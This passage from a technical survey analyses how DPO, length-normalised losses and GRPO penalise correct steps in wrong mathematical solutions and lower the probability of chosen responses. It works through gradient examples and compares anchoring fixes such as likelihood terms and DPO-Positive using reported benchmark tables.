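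*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal coefficients do not produce equal changes. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's current probability. A coefficient of 0.05 therefore pushes down a rejected token's logit by 0.0005 if the token has probability 0.99, and by 0.04 if it has probability 0.2.

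Much of a written solution consists of near-certain tokens, such as the result of an easy sum once the sum is on the page, so the penalty falls mainly on places where several tokens were plausible. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found the same factor, $1 - \pi$, when analysing penalties in reinforcement learning, and argue that it protects basic knowledge. This protection weakens if training lowers the token's probability, because $1 - \pi$ then grows.

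### Four premises

The argument needs four claims to be true:

1. Wrong solutions contain many correct steps.
2. The loss lowers the probability of those steps.
3. The chosen response does not make up for this.
4. The damage carries over to new problems.

The claim that wrong solutions contain many correct steps is well supported. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) starts from the principle that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Only 35% of solutions are then fully correct, but the wrong ones still contain 8.5 correct steps on average. Real errors are not independent, since one wrong number can make the steps that use it wrong too. But in Lightman and colleagues' data, roughly 70% of the labelled steps in wrong solutions were correct, assuming right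 and wrong solutions had about equally many labelled steps.

*ProbePO* (2026), which proposes assigning different credit to different parts of a response, gives a real example from the MATH test. A small reasoning model working on a parallelogram problem derives the value 10, then reuses a wrong ratio and answers 5. GRPO would penalise every token equally. *ProbePO* puts the strongest penalty on the reversal and a weaker one on the earlier derivation.

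### A worked pair

Whether the loss lowers the probability of correct steps is harder to assess, because it depends on how the two responses in a pair are related. Suppose a problem asks how many eggs are left from three boxes of four after five eggs break, and each number and symbol is one token.

- Chosen: 3×4=12. 12−5=7
- Rejected: 3×4=12. 12−5=8

The first ten tokens are the same in both solutions, and so is the text before each of them. Each of these tokens therefore contributes equal and opposite gradient terms, which cancel. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives this for all tokens before the first difference. Only the last position contributes to the update, which raises the logit of "7" by 0.05 and lowers that of "8" by 0.05. For this pair, a sequence-level loss assigns credit as precisely as any token-level method could.

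Some versions of the argument leave this out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the gradient flows through every token position in both responses, which is true of the separate terms but not of their sum. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) criticises whole-solution preferences because wrong solutions may share long correct openings with right ones. Under DPO, these shared openings are the only part of a wrong solution that receives no direct penalty. They receive no reward either, and Fodeh and colleagues add that if the model gives a correct token in the shared opening a low probability, DPO does nothing to raise it.

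Now let the rejected solution reach 12 by another route:

- Chosen: 3×4=12. 12−5=7
- Rejected: 4+4+4=12. 12−5=8

The two solutions differ from the first token, so no later terms cancel exactly. The loss now penalises "4+4+4=12", which is correct. At the first position, where both solutions follow the same prompt, the logit of "4" falls by the full 0.05. If the model gives "12" a probability of 0.99 after "4+4+4=", that logit falls by only 0.0005. The update therefore mostly discourages the model from starting with repeated addition and hardly affects its ability to add. The mistake is the final "8". If its probability was 0.3, its logit falls by 0.035, so judged by direct effects on the logits, the loss penalises a sound choice of method more than the wrong subtraction.

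Both solutions also contain "12−5=". Fodeh and colleagues note that the updates to identical tokens need not cancel once the text before them differs. The model probably treats the two contexts alike, so much of the increase in probability from the chosen solution and the decrease from the rejected one offset each other. This similarity can also lower the probability of the chosen response, because the updates for the two texts interfere. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified model and responses that differ in a single token, that one DPO step leaves the probability of the chosen tokens before that token unchanged but lowers the probability of the identical text after it.

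For most datasets, the example with two different routes is more realistic. If two independent samples agree at each position with probability 0.9, they share only nine tokens on average before they diverge. Long shared openings arise mainly in pairs built by branching from a common beginning. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-o1 v2*, took their pairs from a search tree and chose wrong solutions that shared as little as possible with the right ones, because they believed that overlap harms DPO. Under the DPO gradient, this choice exposes more correct steps to the penalty.

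Yin and colleagues also masked any opening the two solutions still shared, so that it would not contribute to the loss. In plain DPO this mask has no effect, because the terms for the shared tokens cancel. Their MATH score rose from 48.6 to 51.0 when they added it, but their recipe already included an SFT loss on the chosen response, which the mask may also have altered. The gain is also only 12 problems out of 500, which could be chance.

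### Length normalisation breaks the cancellation

Some preference losses divide each response's score by its length. SimPO divides the log-probability, and *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, describes a version of DPO that uses the mean log-ratio per token with a beta of 5. Dividing by length is meant to remove a bias, since a sum over more tokens can produce a larger margin for reasons unrelated to quality.

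Division by length has a side effect on shared openings. A token in the chosen response now has the weight $1/|y_w|$ and the same token in the rejected response has the weight $1/|y_l|$, where the bars denote length in tokens. The combined coefficient for a token in a shared opening is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)$$

The coefficient on a shared token is zero only when both responses have the same length. If the chosen response is longer, the coefficient is negative, and training lowers the probability of the shared opening. For example, with a correct chosen solution of 200 tokens, a rejected one of 100 tokens and a beta of 5, each shared token has a coefficient of $2.5 \times (0.005 - 0.01) = -0.0125$ at the start of training. Each remaining token of the chosen solution has a coefficient of the same size but positive, +0.0125.

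If the lengths were reversed, the shared opening would gain probability. The direction depends on which response is longer, not on whether the opening is correct. Training on a dataset in which the right solutions are usually longer, perhaps because they include a check of the answer, would repeatedly penalise shared correct openings. Masking those openings would help. The effect probably had little to do with SimPO's declines on GSM8K in 2024, because answers to general instructions rarely share long openings.

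### Compensation from the chosen response

The loss also raises the probability of correct steps in the chosen response, with the same coefficient it applies to the rejected response. A step that every correct solution must contain appears in every chosen response, so even within a single pair the loss raises its probability at least as often as it lowers it. The steps at risk are optional ones that occur only in the rejected response, such as an alternative method, an unusual but valid wording or a useful check.

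The push towards chosen responses and the push away from rejected ones may also differ in strength. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on UltraFeedback. At regular intervals, they measured how far each push moved the model towards the answers it gave at the end of training. The push towards chosen responses was stronger at first, but the push away from rejected ones later dominated. Both have the same coefficient, so the difference must come from the gradients themselves. The factor $1 - \pi$, which grows as a rejected token becomes less probable, probably contributes.

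Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, found a similar imbalance on MATH, where gradients from wrong solutions were consistently larger than those from right ones. The chosen response therefore may not fully offset the penalty on correct steps in the rejected one, even when the two solutions have much in common.

### Implicit credit in DPO

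The gradient describes a single update, and the combined effect of many updates on different pairs may be different. Updates tend to cancel for tokens that occur equally often in chosen and rejected responses, while tokens that occur mainly in rejected responses accumulate a penalty. Training on whole responses can therefore pick out the tokens that matter.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues worked out where this process should end. For the optimal model $\pi^*$, the log-ratio of each token satisfies

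$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V^*_{t+1} - V^*_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the token itself, and $V^*_t$ and $V^*_{t+1}$ are the values before and after it. Each value is the total reward expected from that point under the optimal model, minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A correct but unremarkable step has no reward of its own and barely changes the chance of success, so its log-ratio should end near zero. In the eggs example, perfect training would not make the model avoid repeated addition unless that method led to more mistakes.

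Rafailov and colleagues also looked for such credit in Pythia-2.8B, which they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. The author of one post, about a job interview, had received an offer of 38,000 dollars for an entry-level position. The researchers changed the summary to describe an offer of 250,000 dollars for a management position, then computed the implicit reward of each token. The rewards for the tokens of both errors stood out, while the remaining tokens had much the same values as before. The second error stood out even with the first already in the model's context.

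They call this an encouraging early sign that needs larger-scale study. The evidence is a few coloured summaries with conspicuous factual errors, and nobody checked the model's credit assignment against known mistakes. A wrong sign in the middle of a derivation is much harder to spot than these errors. Real training may also stop well short of the optimum.

### Average credit over many samples

A related reply concerns on-policy reinforcement learning, where the model keeps producing new solutions as it trains. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists relying on many samples as one of the usual answers to the credit assignment problem. Penalties on a useful step matter little if rewards outweigh them on average.

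Suppose a useful step appears in 80% of a model's solutions to some problem. Solutions with the step succeed 60% of the time, and solutions without it always fail. Overall, 48% of solutions succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a correct solution has an advantage of 1 − 0.48 = 0.52 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.48. The average advantage of the step is then

$$0.6 \times 0.52 - 0.4 \times 0.48 = 0.12$$

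The step is penalised in 40% of the solutions that contain it, but its net credit is positive. The alternatives the model writes in its place have an average advantage of −0.48. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which here roughly doubles both values without changing their signs.

On-policy training also corrects itself. If chance in early updates reduced the share of solutions with the step from 80% to 20%, overall success would fall to 12%. The average advantage of the step would then rise to 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48, and training would reinforce each occurrence four times as strongly as before.

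The step can gain probability even if right solutions earn no reward. Suppose the step is a single choice with probability 0.8, and only wrong solutions are penalised, by 1 each. Of 100 solutions, 32 contain the step and fail, and each lowers the step's logit by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Another 20 omit the step and fail, and each raises the logit by 0.8, because penalising the alternative shifts probability to the step. These changes sum to 20 × 0.8 − 32 × 0.2 = 9.6, a net increase.

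A small fixed dataset provides much less of this averaging. If two ways of writing a step are equally good, the relevant pairs are those in which the chosen response uses one and the rejected response uses the other. With a single such pair, the loss penalises only one version. With 100 pairs, one version will typically be rejected, by chance, in about ten more pairs than the other, and further passes over the data repeat that imbalance instead of averaging it out. Fixed data also lack the self-correction, because a useful step that has become rare does not return in new successful samples. DPO's shrinking coefficient limits the total damage from each pair but does not reverse it.

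More data does not help if the bias is systematic. If the chosen solutions come from a strong model that writes "3×4" and the rejected ones from a weak model that writes "4+4+4", the label predicts the wording in every pair. The loss cannot separate this difference in style from the errors in the rejected solutions.

### Training on penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues directly tested whether penalising whole wrong solutions destroys good reasoning. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. For each batch, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, and a checker marked them. One run used only the wrong solutions and applied the same penalty to every token in them, so no correct step was directly rewarded. Another run used only the right solutions.

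The table shows the results in per cent. AMC23 contains problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, and pass@256 allows 256 attempts at each problem.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@1 | MATH pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.2 | 6.1 | 41.0 | 96.9 |
| penalties only | 75.7 | 10.0 | 60.9 | 96.9 |
| praise only | 74.1 | 11.6 | 62.6 | 91.2 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 95.5 |
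| PPO | 76.6 | 8.5 | 62.0 | 96.3 |

Penalties alone raised the MATH score by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did. They also improved results on two competitions outside the training set, so any damage to correct steps did not outweigh the benefits on new problems. The model also kept its full range of solutions. Rewards alone lowered MATH pass@256 by almost six points because they concentrated probability on solutions that had already worked.

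This result has limits. Accuracy declined noticeably when penalty-only training continued for hundreds of updates. A variant that also rewarded correct solutions, at a tenth of the normal weight, avoided this decline and reached 76.6 on MATH, so long runs do seem to need some reward for correct solutions. The experiments also focused on Qwen models, which were already strong in mathematics. The second model, Qwen3-4B, scored 94.0 on MATH after penalty-only training with its long reasoning mode switched off, but it could already score 94.5 with that mode on. The training may mostly have brought out an ability the model already had.

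Another finding fits poorly with the idea that the harm comes mainly from penalising the correct steps in wrong solutions. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites Hamdan and Yuret's finding that near misses provide a much stronger learning signal than random wrong solutions. Near misses contain the most correct steps, so if penalising those steps did serious damage, one would expect near misses to be the worst training material.

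### Wrong solutions in a fixed dataset

Penalties succeed on fresh samples, but they may work differently in DPO, which usually trains on fixed pairs. In a closer comparison, Oh and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each MATH training problem, kept this dataset fixed and trained three models on it with various losses. The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of mathematics tests.

| Model | Before | SFT | DPO |
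|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.75 | 40.79 | 47.85 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.56 | 45.73 | 45.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.63 | 28.96 | 29.66 |

DPO did not lower the average for any model. It raised the average for Qwen3-4B-Base by nine points, seven more than SFT, which has no rejected responses to penalise. Many of the wrong solutions must have contained correct steps that DPO penalised, but the comparison with rejected solutions still helped more than it hurt.

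The same study also tested a different loss, a simple form of reinforcement learning on the fixed solutions with a reward of +1 for right and −1 for wrong. Under this loss, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct eventually collapsed suddenly. Oh and colleagues attribute this to excessive penalties on tokens that right and wrong solutions share. Their remedy weights each solution by an estimate of its probability later in training, which weakens the penalty on a wrong solution before the penalty does harm. With this change, training remained stable, and the average for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 46.26 to 51.77.

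The remedy applies a single weight to the whole solution, which reduces the penalty on correct and incorrect steps alike. So although excessive penalties can cause a collapse, as the argument predicts, preventing one does not necessarily require better credit assignment.

### The premises that survive

Wrong solutions contain many correct steps, and a sequence-level loss penalises some of them. In plain DPO, the direct penalty applies only after the two responses diverge, and it is weak wherever the model gives the next token a probability near 1. With length normalisation, the penalty also applies to the opening the responses share if the chosen response is longer than the rejected one.

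The claim that the chosen response does not offset the penalty is only partly true. Steps that every correct solution needs are reinforced in chosen responses as well as penalised in rejected ones, while optional steps and alternative wordings may only be penalised, especially in small datasets. The weakest premise is that the damage carries over to new problems. As a general rule, it conflicts with the gains from penalty-only training and from DPO on fixed mathematics pairs. It could still hold for long training runs, large updates, or pairs in which style predicts the label. If so, finer credit assignment should help most under those conditions and make little difference when a model trains on plenty of its own fresh solutions.

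## Why correct solutions lose probability, and losses that hold it up

Preference training can make the chosen response less likely. In mathematics, a model may become less likely to write a solution that a checker has marked correct, even while the margin over the rejected solution grows and the loss falls. This suggests another explanation for the measured declines, and a simpler fix. A loss that keeps the probability of whole correct solutions from falling might prevent the damage without finer credit assignment.

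### Why the loss permits the fall

The DPO loss does not change if the log-probabilities of both responses shift by the same amount. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this property likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. Once the margin between the responses is large, the updates fade even if both responses have become improbable, and nothing raises the chosen response's probability again.

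In mathematics, a checker always ranks the correct solution above the wrong one, but the Bradley–Terry model gives a preference probability of 100% only when the difference in reward is infinite. Oh and colleagues point out that fully minimising the loss would therefore drive the probability of the wrong solution to zero, whatever the value of beta.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". Because probabilities sum to one, other responses must gain the probability that the chosen one loses. They call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. On a mathematics problem, a shift to another correct solution would be benign.

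Some displacement may be unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument for this. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model equals minus a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. Developers often fine-tune a model on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes those responses resemble samples from the reference model. Any change to the model then tends to lower their average log-probability. This cannot be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped this fine-tuning.

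None of this fully explains why the chosen response loses probability, since every DPO update also includes a push to raise the probability of each chosen token. According to most explanations, the push to lower the probability of the rejected response outweighs it. That push also affects the chosen response because the same parameters produce both.

### Identical text after a one-token difference

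Pal and colleagues, who proposed the DPO-Positive loss in 2024, saw the probability of chosen responses fall in datasets where the chosen and rejected responses were nearly identical. They analysed pairs that differ in one token, and *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* reworks their analysis position by position. The correct token gains probability where the responses differ, and only the shared text after it loses probability.

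The drop in probability comes from the factor $1 - \pi$ in the gradient. Let $s_w$ be the probability of a shared token after the correct text, and $s_l$ its probability after the wrong text. The chosen response raises the token's logit in proportion to $1 - s_w$, and the rejected response lowers it in proportion to $1 - s_l$. The analysis assumes that the token is more probable after correct text ($s_w > s_l$), which makes the downward push stronger. It also assumes that the two contexts share the same logits, so the two pushes combine into a net decrease.

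Suppose the preferred solution ends "12−5=7 eggs" and the rejected one ends "12−5=8 eggs". The model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.95 after the 7 and 0.80 after the 8, with the rest on a single alternative token. Per unit of step size, the update changes the logit of "eggs" by 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15 and raises the alternative's logit by 0.15. The log-probability of "eggs" after the correct number then falls by about 0.015 times the step size. If "7" and "8" had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the log-probability of "7" would rise by 0.8 times the step size. It would take 54 shared tokens like "eggs" to cancel that gain.

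So a chosen solution can lose probability overall while the model gets better at the one calculation that matters, with the drop spread over the wording that follows it. A fall in the whole solution's log-probability does not by itself show that the model reasons worse.

A small experiment in *A Common Pitfall* fits this analysis. The experiment used DPO to train GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were single words, "Positive" or "Negative", the probability of the chosen response rose. It fell when both responses continued with "sentiment", and fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

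### Gradient entanglement

*A Common Pitfall* extends the explanation to arbitrary pairs. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. To a first approximation, one DPO step changes those log-probabilities by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

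Here $C$ is a positive number that includes the learning rate. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when the same parameter change would make both responses more likely, a coupling the paper calls gradient entanglement. The margin still grows, because the difference between the two changes is $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative.

The chosen response loses probability when $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle > \|g_w\|^2$, or equivalently when the cosine of the angle between the two gradients exceeds $\|g_w\| / \|g_l\|$. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so this happens only if the rejected gradient is longer. For example, if the chosen gradient has length 3 and the rejected gradient has length 5, the chosen response loses probability whenever the cosine is above 0.6. If the chosen gradient is longer and the two point in similar enough directions, the problem is instead that the rejected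 response also becomes more likely.

The formula also shows how an anchoring term helps. The loss weights the push towards the chosen response by $d_w$ and the push away from the rejected one by $d_l$. DPO makes these weights equal, and an anchoring term increases $d_w$. The chosen response's probability then rises as long as the cosine is below $(d_w/d_l)\,\|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$. In the example, doubling $d_w$ raises this limit from 0.6 to 1.2, and since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the chosen response can no longer lose probability.

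However, the anchored loss now lowers the probability of the rejected response only if the cosine is below $(d_l/d_w)\,\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, which is 0.83 in the example. For more similar pairs, it makes the wrong solution more likely as well.

Results from training Mistral-7B on Reddit summaries broadly matched these predictions. DPO and R-DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, while the four losses with an explicit term for the chosen response (CPO, DPO-Positive, RRHF and SLiC-HF) consistently raised its log-probability. These runs tracked probabilities in a summarisation task, so they provide no evidence about reasoning.

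### Similar embeddings and the CHES score

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can happen even with short responses and few examples. They trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with a single token as each response. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell at one point from 0.99 to 0.03. Most of the tokens that gained probability were variants of "yes", so this displacement was benign. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

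They attribute this to how training moves the hidden embedding, the vector that a language model computes from the text so far. The model computes each token's logit as the inner product of the hidden embedding with a vector for that token. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction largely cancels what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning. Tokens whose vectors point in that direction therefore gain probability, even if they mean the opposite of "No".

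For longer responses, Razin and colleagues proved that similar hidden embeddings also contribute. They summarise this in the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the chosen response and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one, then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the entanglement condition, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. It takes far less compute, since it only requires running the model over the dataset once.

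To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, the measure Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not predict the loss. The one-token analysis by Pal and colleagues may still hold for near-identical pairs, which are presumably rare in a dataset of general chat answers.

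High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response. Almost all hidden embeddings point in broadly similar directions, so each extra token in that response adds to $H_l$ and raises the first term. This may matter for mathematics, where wrong solutions can be long-winded and developers sometimes choose short correct solutions over long ones.

The most serious displacement Razin and colleagues found concerned safety. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct only to refuse harmful requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the preference pairs, both responses were refusals. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. The researchers did not test mathematics or code, and they note that displacement may often be benign in general instruction training.

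### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) described another mechanism, the squeezing effect, which concerns where probability goes when training penalises an already unlikely token. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that such penalties occur in DPO, reinforcement learning and attempts to make models forget data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simple softmax classifier by giving the rejected response a negative learning rate.

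Softmax turns logits into probabilities. Penalising token $l$ with step size $\eta$ lowers its logit by $\eta(1 - p_l)$ and raises the logit of every other token $j$ by $\eta p_j$, so the most probable of these other tokens gets the largest increase. The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$ in two cases where only token D is penalised.

| Token | Unlikely D: before | after | Likely D: before | after |
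|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| D (penalised) | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

When D is unlikely, the penalty takes almost no probability from it, but B and C lose about a third of theirs to A. If B is a correct but less common continuation, it becomes less likely even though the error was in D. When D is likely, every alternative gains. For a small step, token $j$ gains only if $p_j + p_l$ exceeds the sum of the squares of all the probabilities.

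The effect is therefore strongest when the rejected responses come from another model, because the trained model already assigns them low probability. Fresh samples from the trained model consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability. This is consistent with the finding that penalty-only training on a model's own solutions raised accuracy without narrowing its range of solutions.

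Squeezing acts after the chosen and rejected responses diverge, where each rejected token is penalised in a context that the chosen response does not share. It can still affect the chosen response if the model treats the two contexts alike. Where a chosen and a rejected token compete at the same position, squeezing does not directly lower the chosen token, because the combined updates raise its logit and lower the rejected token's. Squeezing also helps when the favoured token A is correct, because it makes A more likely.

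### Falling probability in reasoning models

Eurus-7B showed displacement on reasoning data when Yuan and colleagues trained it with DPO, but not with KTO or NCA. Under all three methods, the implicit rewards of rejected solutions kept falling, and the margin between chosen and rejected solutions kept growing. Under DPO, the rewards of chosen solutions also fell below zero, so the model had become less likely than the reference model to write them. Under KTO and NCA, the rewards of chosen solutions rose and stayed positive.

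Yuan and colleagues suggest that this matters more for reasoning than for chat. A chat prompt has many acceptable answers, so the relative preference may be all that counts. In mathematics, wrong solutions greatly outnumber correct ones, so probability that leaves a correct solution can easily end up on a wrong one. The curves are consistent with the drop in Eurus's scores under DPO, but they do not show where the probability went.

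Oh and colleagues compared the gradients directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on preference pairs from three sources: one-word sentiment labels for film reviews, chat dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and solutions to MATH problems. The gradient for raising the preferred response opposed the gradient for lowering the rejected one far more on MATH than on the other two datasets. Wrong MATH solutions also have larger gradients than correct ones, so both parts of the condition for the preferred response to lose probability were met. Response length also differs greatly across the three datasets, so the comparison does not separate the effect of mathematics from that of long responses in general.

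Displacement alone does not make a model worse at reasoning. When Oh and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on fixed solutions, the log-probabilities of right and wrong solutions both fell, yet average accuracy rose from 38.75% to 46.26%. In a longer run, right solutions kept losing probability, and accuracy on MATH-500 dropped clearly at around 14,000 steps.

### The same effect in GRPO

Online reinforcement learning avoids stale data but still penalises wrong solutions, so it can also make correct ones less likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this effect one question at a time in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight solutions to a question from a model, updated the model once with GRPO, and recorded the change in the average log-probability of the correct solutions. They then restored the original parameters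 and moved to the next question.

The correct solutions to many questions barely gained probability, and on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, those to a sizeable share of questions became less likely. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties and kept only the rewards, the gains were much larger, and several times larger on many of the worst-affected questions.

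Those questions tended to have wrong solutions that were nearly right, including some with a correct answer in the wrong format. This is consistent with the theory that a wrong solution does more harm the more its hidden embeddings resemble those of the correct ones. GRPO's normalisation increases the harm on easy questions. If seven of eight solutions are correct, the wrong one has an advantage of −2.65, while each correct one has an advantage of only +0.38. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theorem to models that call search tools and identifies low-probability wrong responses as a second aggravating factor.

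Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on rewards alone, without penalties, generally raised the probability of known correct solutions more than full GRPO did, but the model scored 1.3% lower on average on new problems. On some questions, the correct solutions gained more probability with penalties than without.

### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest repair is to add a term that rewards the chosen response for being likely in absolute terms. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

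$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and a beta of 0.1. For a chosen solution of 200 tokens, the new term adds a coefficient of 1/200 = 0.005 to each token, a tenth of DPO's initial 0.05. But DPO's coefficient shrinks as the margin grows, and at a margin of about 2.9 the two are equal. Beyond that, the likelihood term is the stronger of the two, so it keeps supporting the correct solution after the comparison has done most of its work.

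Pang and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-Chat, a model from 2023, write 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, then paired correct solutions with wrong ones. The table shows GSM8K accuracy after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| none | 55.6 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 |

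Plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen solutions, most of all when the model had already been trained on them with SFT, as the argument from KL divergence predicts. Adding the extra term raised their probability. The rejected solutions were still useful, since the combined loss beat SFT on the chosen solutions by eight points. Three more rounds, each with new samples, brought the score to 81.6. On MATH, the whole procedure raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8%.

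Plain DPO improved on the starting model here, so the likelihood term increased a gain and had no damage to repair. The term did repair damage in a more recent test, reported in *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), where the goal was to shorten the reasoning of a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The chosen response was the shortest correct solution, and the rejected one was either much longer or both longer and wrong.

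| Training on the same pairs | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.8 | 92.4 |
| DPO | 51.3 | 90.4 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 55.8 | 92.8 |

Adding the likelihood term reversed the entire drop under DPO without using any information about individual steps. Shorter answers cannot explain that drop, because correct answers were even shorter with the term than without it. The long rejected responses probably made displacement more likely, given how length affects the CHES score. The differences are modest, about 1.4 problems on AIME and 12 on MATH-500, though Pan and colleagues averaged results over 16 runs.

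The same DPO run did far more harm to programming. LiveCodeBench accuracy fell from 31.3% to 17.0%, although the training data contained only mathematics. Pan and colleagues do not report a LiveCodeBench score for training on the same pairs with the likelihood term, so it is unclear whether that term would have prevented the drop. The corresponding DPO run on a 1.5B model left its LiveCodeBench score unchanged.

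SimPO has no anchor either, because its loss depends only on the length-normalised margin. In the Reddit summary runs in *A Common Pitfall*, the average log-probabilities of both responses fell during SimPO training. Pan and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO plus the likelihood term on a second set of pairs. SimPO scored 53.8% on AIME 2024 and 91.8% on MATH-500, both slightly below the starting model, while DPO plus the likelihood term scored 58.3% and 92.8%. The two losses also differ in other ways, so the likelihood term may not account for the whole gap.

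### DPO-Positive and the limits of anchoring

DPO-Positive intervenes only when the chosen response has fallen below its reference probability. With $\rho$ again the ratio of trained to reference probability, Oh and colleagues write its loss for one pair as

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0, -\log \rho(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

If the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model, the last term is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. If it is less likely, the weight on raising its probability increases from $\beta$ to $\beta + \lambda$.

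Oh and colleagues tested this loss and several others on fixed sets of the models' own MATH solutions. The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 38.75 | 43.56 | 29.63 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 40.79 | 45.73 | 28.96 |
| DPO | 47.85 | 45.58 | 29.66 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 45.30 | 45.65 | 29.49 |
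| DPO-Positive | 44.94 | 47.15 | 25.04 |
| KTO | 46.23 | 46.36 | 29.32 |
| reinforcement learning, rewards of +1 and −1 | 46.26 | 47.38 | 29.67 |
| the same with FPA | 51.77 | 49.39 | 30.86 |

On Qwen3-4B-Base, both anchored losses did worse than plain DPO. Oh and colleagues tried four strengths of the likelihood term and three of DPO-Positive, and none averaged above 45.3, while the lowest of three plain DPO runs with different random seeds averaged 46.2. The likelihood term raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered MATH-500 from 69.4 to 64.7, so testing on GSM8K alone would have made the term look like an improvement.

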